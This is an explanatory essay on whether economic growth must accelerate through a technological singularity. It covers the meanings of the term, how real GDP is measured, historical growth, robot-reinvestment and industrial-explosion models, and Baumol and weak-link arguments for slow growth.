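# Whether economic growth must keep accelerating through a technological singularity

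## The meanings of singularity, growth and economic value

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, usually machine intelligence, improves so fast that the future beyond it is hard to predict. The word has been used this way since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Whether the economy would speed up along with the technology, as many people assume, depends a good deal on what a writer means by "singularity" and on what economists count when they measure growth.

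### Four senses of the word

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, many of them overlapping. In one, technology grows exponentially or faster "with linked economical growth and social change". That phrase, which Sandberg puts in parentheses, assumes a link that needs its own argument.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The argument doesn't depend on any claim about wages, prices or output. Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay *The Coming Technological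 Singularity* gave the idea its name, also made superhuman intelligence central. Without it, Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", with technology advancing faster than people found uses for it.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) described a broader process, in which the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. He predicted that the twenty-first century would therefore bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. Change would eventually become fast enough to amount to "a rupture in the fabric of human history", though growth rates would stay finite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer can hardly see past, rather than to a point of infinity.

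In the stricter mathematical sense, a curve has a singularity at a finite date if it rises without limit as that date approaches. The best-known social example is a population curve. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve matched the actual population fairly well for three decades but began to diverge from it around 1993. On the predicted day the world had a little over 8 billion people. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Luis Rocha (2026),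 in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, thinks von Foerster never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down.

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2017), uses a fourth sense, in which the singularity is the point after which information technology makes economic growth rise ever faster. Nordhaus set the threshold at growth of 20% a year, and tests on US data suggested that it was not near. Growth accelerates through this kind of singularity by definition, which is useful for measurement but gives no reason to expect the acceleration to happen. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but Nordhaus wrote that such gains have "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth".

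For Good, the quantity that grows explosively is machine intelligence; for Kurzweil, it is technology in general; for von Foerster, it is population; and for Nordhaus, it is economic output. Inferring explosive growth in one of these from explosive growth in another requires an argument.

### How growth curves differ

Strictly, a quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage in every period, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". Growth is superexponential if the percentage keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case of superexponential growth, in which the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date.

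Suppose three quantities all start at 100. The first grows by 10% every year. The second grows by 10% in the first year, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. The third follows the formula 400 ÷ (4 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years since the start.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 133 |
| 2 | 121 | 132 | 200 |
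| 3 | 133 | 172 | 400 |
| 4 | 146 | 240 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. Von Foerster's curve had the same property. In 1960, with 66 years to go, the population was doubling about every 30 years. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

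The quantity in the middle column grows by 100% in its tenth year and by 1,000% in its hundredth, but it is finite in every year. A run of rising growth rates therefore does not prove that a mathematical singularity lies ahead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes this point about measurements of AI progress.

Economists usually model such feedback with the equation

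d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the quantity, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it increases, *k* is a positive constant and *r* sets how strongly that speed depends on *A*. Growth is exponential when *r* = 1 and hyperbolic when *r* is above 1 (the last column of the table has *r* = 2). When *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity gets bigger. Other formulas give growth between exponential and hyperbolic. If the speed is proportional to *A* multiplied by its own logarithm, for example, growth is doubly exponential, which means it overtakes every ordinary exponential but still has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil claims that computing grows this way, with computer speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

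Hyperbolic growth also faces a practical obstacle, because improvement comes in rounds that take time, as when one AI system helps to build its successor. If every round takes at least, say, a week, then only a finite number fit in before any given date, and the curve cannot reach infinity by that date however large the gain from each round. To reach it, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a reason to expect superexponential growth without a singularity, and casts doubt on whether anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. The open question about the economy is whether growth speeds up a great deal over a finite period.

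Fast growth is also different from accelerating growth. In writing about AI and the economy, "explosive growth" usually means that world output grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 3% a year output doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in a little over two and a half. An economy that jumped to 30% and stayed there would be growing explosively without accelerating further, while one whose growth rose from 3.0% to 3.1% to 3.2% would be accelerating, but too slightly for most people to notice.

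### How real GDP works

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of what a country produces in a year for final use. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it can rise with prices even if output doesn't. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Statisticians can't add computers to haircuts directly, so they divide what people spend on each by an index of its price. If spending on computers stays at $1,000 while the price index halves, measured computer output doubles. Any error in the price index therefore causes an error in measured growth.

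The growth of the total is then an average. Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, writes it for consumer goods as

*g* = *σ*₁*g*₁ + *σ*₂*g*₂ + … + *σ*ₙ*g*ₙ

where *g*₁ is the percentage growth in the quantity of the first good and *σ*₁ is its spending share, the fraction of all spending that goes to it. If a good takes 20% of spending, a 1% increase in its quantity adds 0.2% to the total. A good on which people spend next to nothing adds next to nothing, unless its quantity grows at an enormous rate.

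Take an economy with two goods, which Nordhaus calls information and handicrafts, and give it some invented numbers. In year 1 people buy 20 units of information and 80 units of handicrafts, all at $1 each, so information has a spending share of 20%. Over the next year the quantity of information grows by 50% and that of handicrafts by 1%. Real growth is

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 1% = 10.8%

Suppose also that information has become so cheap that the 30 units now cost $10 in total, while people spend $90 on the 80.8 units of handicrafts. Total spending is $100 in both years, so nominal GDP is unchanged, even though real GDP has risen by more than a tenth.

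Suppose information again grows by 50% and handicrafts by 1%. Information starts this time with a 10% share of spending, so real growth is 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 1%, or 5.9%. Total growth over the two years is 17.3%. This method, called chain weighting, calculates growth in each period using current spending shares and compounds the results. The older method uses the prices of a base year throughout, and with year 1 prices it gives 26.6% for the same two years.

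Economists have a good reason to prefer a chained index. A base-year index keeps counting each unit of information as worth a dollar long after people have come to value an extra unit at far less. Trammell gives the example of a world whose oceans have turned into orange juice. At last year's juice price, that world would be enormously rich, but in fact people near the shore would just have free orange juice.

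Chain weighting does not remove all the arbitrariness. The same change in quantities in the first year counts as 10.8% growth at the prices from the start of that year, but 4.4% at the prices from its end. Both figures are defensible, and statisticians often use one in between. The gap narrows when they measure more often. It is widest when a price collapses between measurements or a new good appears, and both would presumably happen often in a technological singularity.

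### Price, spending and benefit

In the example, the price of information fell by two thirds in the first year, the quantity rose by half, and spending on it halved. Buyers had more information and $10 to spare, although someone who looked only at revenue would conclude that information had become less important. Spending on handicrafts rose by $10, but people got less than one extra unit for it.

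A buyer's benefit differs from both price and spending. Suppose a driver would pay up to $50 a month for a navigation app that costs $10. The driver spends $10 and gets $40 of benefit beyond the price, which economists call consumer surplus. If the app becomes free, spending drops to zero and the surplus rises to $50. The app then has no weight in GDP growth, so further improvements to it don't directly affect that growth.

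Prices still show what a little more of a good is worth to buyers, so spending shares make sensible weights for measuring changes from one month to the next. But the whole supply can be worth much more than its price suggests. Most people, for example, would pay far more for a year's drinking water than the water company charges them.

Economists have tried to account for new goods through a project called GDP-B (the B is for "benefits"), which surveys people about how much money they would accept to give up various new products, especially free software. Trammell thinks that a perfect survey of this kind would solve the problem of new goods if everyone had the same tastes and those tastes were homothetic, meaning that rich and poor people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions. People's tastes plainly don't meet this condition, so real GDP can fail to track technology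 and welfare even when it is measured without error.

### What "growth declines" can mean

A decline in growth can mean that the growth rate falls or that output itself falls. If an economy of 100 grows by 3% one year and 1% the next, output rises to 103 and then to about 104. People still have more than before, but the gain is smaller. In a recession, output falls, say from 103 to 101. In the journal version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) raises the stagnationists' question of whether growth will "slow and perhaps even reverse". A reversal, in which output shrinks, would be much worse than a slowdown.

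GDP may also fall while people go on consuming as much as ever. Trammell points out that GDP includes the value added by cooking a meal when a restaurant does it, but not when a household does. If household robots replaced restaurants, people might eat better than they do now. Yet, leaving aside sales of the robots, GDP would lose the value the cooks used to add, at least until they found other work. A forecast that growth will turn negative after a great advance in technology could therefore describe either mass impoverishment or households making for themselves what they used to buy.

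### Two questions

Whether economic growth must keep accelerating through a singularity is therefore two questions. One is whether real GDP must grow ever faster if technology improves ever faster. The answer depends heavily on the parts of production that machines fail to speed up and on spending shares, because a good's growth counts only in proportion to its share of spending.

The other question is about value as people judge it, including whatever GDP leaves out. Someone could accept that output will level off and still argue that value will keep rising, because much of what people care about comes from experience, meaning, status or information rather than the quantity of material used. Growth that needs physical resources has to slow eventually, since even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, but Sandberg found it less obvious that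 knowledge, culture or "pure value" has an upper limit. The two questions can have different answers even in a case as small as the navigation app. When it became free, the driver was $10 a month better off, but the app's weight in GDP growth fell to zero.

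## The case that growth must accelerate

People who expect growth to speed up with technology can point out that it has done so before. World output first grew by more than 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, as Tom Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The first tenfold rise took over six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the pattern continued, a third would bring growth to 30% a year within decades.

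David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, found that estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE fit a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2047. His model's estimate for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2034 and 2065.

The last century or so doesn't fit the pattern of accelerating growth. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since around 1900, with no sign of acceleration, and since about 1960 world output has grown more slowly than Roodman's model predicts. Anyone who argues from history therefore has to explain both the long acceleration and why it paused.

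The economist Robin Hanson sees the growth record as a series of jumps rather than Roodman's smooth curve. He thinks the economy doubles at fixed intervals until a rare innovation, such as farming or industry, moves it to a much faster rate. He gave the figures in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Era | What the figures count | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
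| Hunting and gathering | population | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | population and output | about 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | output | about 15 years | 10 |

If the next jump were as large as the last two, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson puts the new doubling time at a week to a month, although dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Either would be far faster than any growth on record, but a 15-year doubling time would also have been far faster than any growth a farming society had seen.

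Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, as Hanson more or less concedes. Another problem is that "output" in the table's second column means different things in different eras. For hunter-gatherers, Hanson has only population figures, which rise from about 10,000 early humans to about 4 million. Population is a fair proxy for output when most people live near subsistence, because extra food lets the population grow. For the industrial era, the figures measure goods and services at market prices, and the essay tentatively extends the pattern back to the growth of animal brains and of the universe. If another jump comes, the quantity that doubles every month could therefore be computing power or the number of robots, and the record gives no particular reason to expect it to be real GDP.

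### People, food and ideas

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop. For most of history, more output meant more food, which fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop is powerful because many people can use the same idea at once. A country that doubles its workers and equipment can duplicate every farm and workshop and double its output with the know-how it already has. If the larger population also comes up with better methods, output more than doubles and can support a still larger population. In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, this is the case where *r* is above 1.

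Some evidence for this comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that developed in isolation from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Population may not be the whole reason, since Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

The loop ended around 1880, when birth rates in the developed countries began to fall while incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Davidson therefore counts the pause as support for the theory, under which growth accelerates only while more output leads to more people.

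There are other explanations. Most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a single transformation around the Industrial Revolution, and Roodman found that growth at that time was faster than his own smooth model could easily explain. If there was one big step, there may be no general tendency to accelerate that machines could revive. Growth may also have levelled off because new ideas became harder to find. Davidson checked this against several growth models and concluded that falling birth rates mattered more. In those models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, even as ideas became harder to find, if population had still risen with output. But the data for ancient times are too poor to settle the matter, and Davidson remains unsure why the acceleration ended.

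Without new kinds of machine, the same theory predicts a slowdown. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, yet this has only kept income growth steady. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will incomes. Whether growth accelerates then depends on whether machines can replace people in the loop.

### Robots that build robots

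Adding more machines to today's economy soon brings diminishing returns, because somebody has to use them. A second laptop is worth much less to an office worker than the first. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the current elasticity between machines and labour at no higher than 1, so scarce labour limits what extra machines can add.

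They then consider machines that can do everything workers do, including building more machines. Suppose there are *K* robots, and each produces *A* robots' worth of goods a year. People reinvest a share *s* of this output in new robots and consume the rest, while a fraction *δ* of the robots wears out. The number of robots then changes at the rate

d*K*/d*t* = *sAK* − *δK*

Dividing by *K* gives the percentage growth rate:

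*g* = *sA* − *δ*

The number of human workers does not appear in the formula. If each robot produces output worth half a robot a year, half of output goes into new robots, and a tenth of the robots wear out each year, then growth is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 15% a year. If each robot instead produces output worth one robot a year, growth is 40%. Doubling *A* more than doubles growth here because the share of robots that wear out stays the same.

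Both cases in the next table start with 1,000 robots. In one, *A* stays at 0.5, and in the other, engineers raise it by 20% a year.

| Year | Robots if *A* stays at 0.5 | *A* if it improves | Growth in robots | Robots if *A* improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 0.50 | 15% | 1,150 |
| 2 | 1,323 | 0.60 | 20% | 1,380 |
| 3 | 1,521 | 0.72 | 26% | 1,739 |
| 4 | 1,749 | 0.86 | 33% | 2,316 |
| 5 | 2,011 | 1.04 | 42% | 3,285 |

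Growth is fast but steady if *A* is fixed. If technology instead improves by the same 20% every year, *A* rises and growth accelerates, becoming doubly exponential. The argument therefore assumes only that technology keeps improving in an economy where machines have replaced labour, not that technology itself accelerates.

If the robots also do the research, *A* improves faster as they multiply, and growth can become hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how strong this loop has to be. They use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort in the US economy eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If the number of robots and the research effort both double, the extra robots double output, and the productivity gain raises it to 2.5 times its original level. Output has then grown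 more than inputs, so the next round is faster. Growth would still accelerate if doubling the robots and other equipment raised production by a little over 60% before the productivity gain.

Automating research alone would do much less. If population grew by 1% a year, and factories and offices still needed people, Bloom's estimate implies that automated research would raise the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33% a year to 0.5%. Growth could be faster for a while first, as investment in automated laboratories increased. Trammell and Korinek note that the returns to research have been far higher in computer chips and software than in the economy as a whole, high enough for each advance in those fields to speed up the next. Whether an intelligence explosion of the kind Good imagined would also speed up growth in the rest of the economy depends on which of these estimates applies.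 It may also depend on profits, because a company that pays for an invention can earn its money back only until somebody makes a better one. If improvements come too quickly, companies may stop paying for them.

A fixed resource also weakens the conclusion. Suppose land, standing for all natural resources, receives a constant 5% of income. The economy then settles at a steady growth rate of about 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 times when machines receive a third of income and cannot replace labour. With technical progress of 1% a year, growth would rise from 1.5% to 20% and then stop accelerating, short of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. If other inputs can substitute for the fixed resource less easily than this assumes, growth eventually stops.

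Trammell and Korinek also explain why full automation might be hard to avoid in the long run. Suppose engineers can build a machine that does any job, but only at an extremely high price. As long as ordinary progress keeps raising wages, the machine will eventually be cheaper than the worker, even without a breakthrough in robotics.

### Where the investment comes from

The robot model takes the reinvested share of output as given. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what determines it. People want a reward for postponing consumption, and they want a bigger one if they expect to be much richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. The return they require is

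*r* = *p* + *ag*

Here *p* is impatience, about 3% a year, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. The number *a*, which Hanson takes to be about 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Investors therefore require a return of 5% at 2% growth, and would require 33% at 30% growth.

The economy also has to offer that return on even the worst project that anyone undertakes. If a project promises more than the going rate, rivals race to start it early, and the race uses up the excess. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects very profitable may therefore not raise growth. To produce explosive growth, it has to raise returns almost everywhere, and in 1998 Hanson found it hard to see how any single technology could. The accumulation of many technologies might do it in about a century and a half. Hanson reached that date by extrapolating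 a rise in saving since 1750, and the estimate for 1750 comes from only two countries.

By the time of the IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson's candidate was a machine that could replace human labour in general. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so such a machine would affect nearly every investment. Hanson expected these machines to be computer copies of human brains, but the economic argument applies equally to any machine that does the same jobs at a low enough cost.

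Trammell and Korinek use the same relationship to ask whether people could halt the acceleration by saving less. Rearranged, it shows that savers choose a consumption growth rate of (*r* − *p*) ÷ *a*. If robots keep getting more productive, *r* keeps rising, and so does this growth rate. People may well save a smaller share of their income as they get richer, but for any fixed value of *a* they won't reduce it fast enough to stop the acceleration. The exception is an economy in which *a* rises without limit because people who already have so much place almost no value on extra consumption.

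### The odds and nine objections

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. This estimate combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows. Economists in a survey that Davidson cites were far more sceptical. On average they expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and each was at least 90% sure that the average would be below 5%. The survey gave them growth data only for the twentieth century, however, and had no questions about AI.

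Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident, although their estimate assumes that AI has already automated nearly all work. Apart from the research loop, they offer two arguments for explosive growth. One is that the AI workforce could grow very quickly. They estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of chips and a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power. At that price, a simple model gives growth above 30% a year if people save at least 20% of output, even with no technical progress. The brain estimate is very uncertain, and explosive growth looks unlikely at the upper end of its range, given the chip prices they used.

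Their other argument allows for incomplete automation. Even if people still had to do a tenth of all tasks, automating the rest could raise output a hundredfold under their mid-range assumptions. If that rise happened within about 17 years, output would grow 30% a year, then more slowly afterward.

They also go through nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
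|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to hold across the world for decades, against enormous incentives | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Land and sunlight leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation spreads slowly | It would probably take 40 years at most, with the biggest gains at the end | Unlikely |
| People can't rely on AI to do what they intend | This would have to keep a large share of tasks in human hands | Unlikely |
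| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Agencies would have to make huge errors, all in the same direction | Unlikely |
| People prefer goods made by people | Output would still rise about eightfold in a pessimistic case | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them replaced labour in general | Very unlikely |
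| Physics sets limits | The limits are too distant to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Even if each objection to explosive growth is unlikely to be right, at least one of them may well be. If five objections were independent and each had a one-in-five chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the objections aren't independent. For example, if large numbers of AI workers turn out to be very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around most of the obstacles, and if they aren't, several obstacles will hold at once. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if automation is nearly complete, and they consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

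Erdil and Besiroglu's treatment of human-made goods is the weakest of their nine replies. It assumes homothetic tastes, meaning that at given prices people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. In such a model, real GDP rises exactly in step with people's satisfaction. But a rich population might spend most of its money on the few things that only people can provide. Erdil and Besiroglu add that even if this held down measured world output, energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively. They are probably right, but they are conceding that physical production could grow much faster than measured output.

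### How fast industry could double

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tries to replace the invented numbers in the robot model with data. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can expand if it reinvests everything. Binder applies that method to an economy in which machines do all the work using American production methods from 2017.

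Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the answer changes as the assumptions become more realistic. These figures are for factories that run day and night except during normal maintenance.

| Assumption added | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.8 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 years |
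| Equipment and buildings take time to finish | 1.2 years |
| People consume roughly half of output | 2.2 years |

A doubling time of 2.2 years means growth of about 38% a year. If factories kept today's working hours, the doubling time would be 3 years, or about 26% a year, so whether growth passes the 30% threshold depends on how many hours factories run. Energy matters more than metals. In a version where firms pay for robots and computers but mining costs stay the same, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.5 years.

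Today's economy grows so much more slowly mainly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. The switch would also take time, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and then another two to double again.

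These calculations hold technology fixed, so they show very fast growth at a constant rate. Growth would accelerate only if the machines improved. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, estimates how quickly that acceleration would come, also starting from a doubling time of about a year. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled between one and five times. If robots cost half as much to make, they could multiply twice as fast.

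Suppose the cost halves after every three doublings. Robots that double every year would need three years to reach a doubling time of six months, another year and a half to reach three months, and so on. All the stages together would fit into six years, so this is a hyperbolic curve, and no real machine could follow it to the end. Forethought looks to animals for an idea of the top speed. In good conditions, a population of rats can double in about six weeks and one of fruit flies in a few days. The comparison shows that complicated things with brains can reproduce that quickly, but it doesn't show that machines could rebuild a whole industrial economy, including its chip factories, at that speed.

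### What "must" requires

The models show that growth would accelerate under certain conditions, and none of these writers thinks it must accelerate regardless. The claim that it must assumes that those conditions will hold. Machines would have to replace labour throughout the economy, including in producing whatever people want to consume. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which robots can make more robots but consumer goods still need human workers. The robots multiply explosively, while consumption grows only as fast as those workers become more productive. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, which might leave enough time to automate the remaining tasks.

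For growth to keep accelerating, the owners of the machines must also keep reinvesting, and competition gives them a reason to. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example in which two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the output of the second. A government that feared its neighbour would therefore have a reason to reinvest, though it might use the extra capacity to build weapons. The pressure to expand would be weaker if the owners felt safe and had all they wanted.

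Finally, people's spending must not shift towards things whose supply grows slowly. Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. If the quantity of machine-made goods grew by 80% a year but they made up only 5% of spending, they would add just 4 percentage points to real GDP growth. GDP also includes investment, so growth would fall this low only after spending on new robots also fell sharply.

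## The case that a few slow tasks hold growth down

A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) attributes this gap to the work that computers leave to people. A computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, technology could advance without limit on most tasks while growth stayed modest for decades.

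Economists call a task a weak link if it limits total output no matter how much of the other tasks gets done. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) says the accident helped to inspire Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of economic development. Jones also takes the accident to show that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but still let the harms come quickly, since damage to one link can do so much harm, for instance if someone used AI to hack the financial system.

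### Why the slow tasks matter more and more

Jones and a Stanford colleague, Christopher Tonetti, built the idea into a model of the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In the model, output comes from a fixed list of tasks. Firms can do any task with workers or with machines, and they choose whichever is cheaper. A machine can replace a person completely within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another. For example, a car factory that doubles its output of engines can't make more cars without more wheels.

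Economists write the elasticity of substitution between tasks as *σ*, though Trammell's growth formula used that letter for spending shares. If *σ* is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another, so output has no ceiling. If *σ* is below 1, the scarce task sets a ceiling. For example, if two tasks are equally important, *σ* is 0.5, and people do one unit of their task, output is 0.5 when machines do one unit of the other, 0.91 when they do ten, and 0.999 when they do a thousand, but it never reaches 1 however much the machines do.

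In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, expand. This Baumol effect pulls average growth down. Suppose people initially split their spending evenly between machine-made goods, whose output grows by 20% a year, and services that people perform, whose output grows by 1%. If *σ* is 0.5, the price of the goods falls faster than their quantity rises.

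| Year | Share of spending on machine-made goods | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The machines improve as quickly in year 30 as they did at the start. If they improved faster, growth would start higher but fall sooner, because at this *σ* even an infinite supply of machine-made goods can at most double output.

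Automation works against the Baumol effect by moving tasks from the slow group to the fast one. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the two forces can balance. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and about two thirds of income still goes to workers, even though they end up doing hardly any of the tasks. The twentieth-century United States looked much like this, with constant automation and growth of about 2% a year.

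They also worked out how much automation an explosion would require. Machines have to take over every task if *σ* is below 1, but partial automation can be enough if *σ* is exactly 1. In one example, machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, yet output becomes infinite at a finite date, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough.

### What infinite productivity would add

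Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks. Call the output of those tasks *X* and the output of all the others *N*. Total output *Y* follows from

*Y*^(−*m*) = *aX*^(−*m*) + *bN*^(−*m*), where *m* = (1 − *σ*) ÷ *σ*

and *a* and *b* are constants for how important each group is. When *σ* is below 1, *m* is positive, so the term with *X* shrinks to zero as *X* becomes infinite.

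In a competitive market, each group's share of spending equals its share of the right-hand side. If the first group starts with a spending share of *s*, losing its term leaves 1 − *s* of the original total. *Y*^(−*m*) therefore falls to 1 − *s* times its old value, which means that output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3, which makes the exponent 0.43, so infinitely good and free software would raise GDP by only 0.9%. In Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, the gain is 2%, which is the result when *σ* = 0.5.

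The potential gain is larger for cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work people could do remotely on a computer. That makes *s* one third, so output is multiplied by 1.5^0.43, a gain of about 19% (they give 18%). At 2% growth, the economy gains that much in nine years anyway.

These figures hold *N* fixed, so the programmers and accountants whom machines replace do no other work. The last column of the table gives the model's results if they all move into the remaining human jobs and do them as well as the people already in them, which would double the labour available there. It divides the economy equally between cognitive work, other human work, and work that machines already do.

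| *σ* | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work | The same, if displaced workers take other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 368% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Retraining half the workforce would take years, and many accountants would make poor electricians, so at first the gain would probably fall between the last two columns. Later it could be larger, as firms built more equipment for the new electricians to use.

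Whether workers can change jobs also explains much of the gap between these numbers and Binder's. If machines did 95% of the economy's work infinitely well and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by a factor of 3.6 at *σ* = 0.3. Binder gets a twentyfold increase by letting everyone move into the 5% of tasks that still need people. Because the simple formula keeps workers in their current jobs, it is a poor guide to the long run. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets them move.

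### The evidence on *σ*

Nobody has measured *σ* directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines in general, which is how easily firms replace one with the other. A review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues puts that elasticity at about 0.3, and two more recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. *σ* itself should be lower than these estimates, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes replacement easier.

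They also look at computers. If *σ* is below 1, the share of income going to computer owners should fall as computing gets cheaper. It fell from 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0% recently, while computing power grew enormously. This is the Baumol effect on a small scale, and it is good evidence that cheap computing hasn't replaced everything else. But the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, when computing was also getting much cheaper, so a low *σ* can't fully explain how the share has changed.

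A harder problem is that the estimates come from how firms responded to ordinary changes in wages and equipment prices, while the formula applies them to infinite productivity. If cognitive work became nearly free, firms might reorganise to use much more of it, as factories did with electricity. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a similar doubt about the whole model. Jones and Tonetti fit it to data from the last 40 years or more, and AI may change the parameters they treat as constant.

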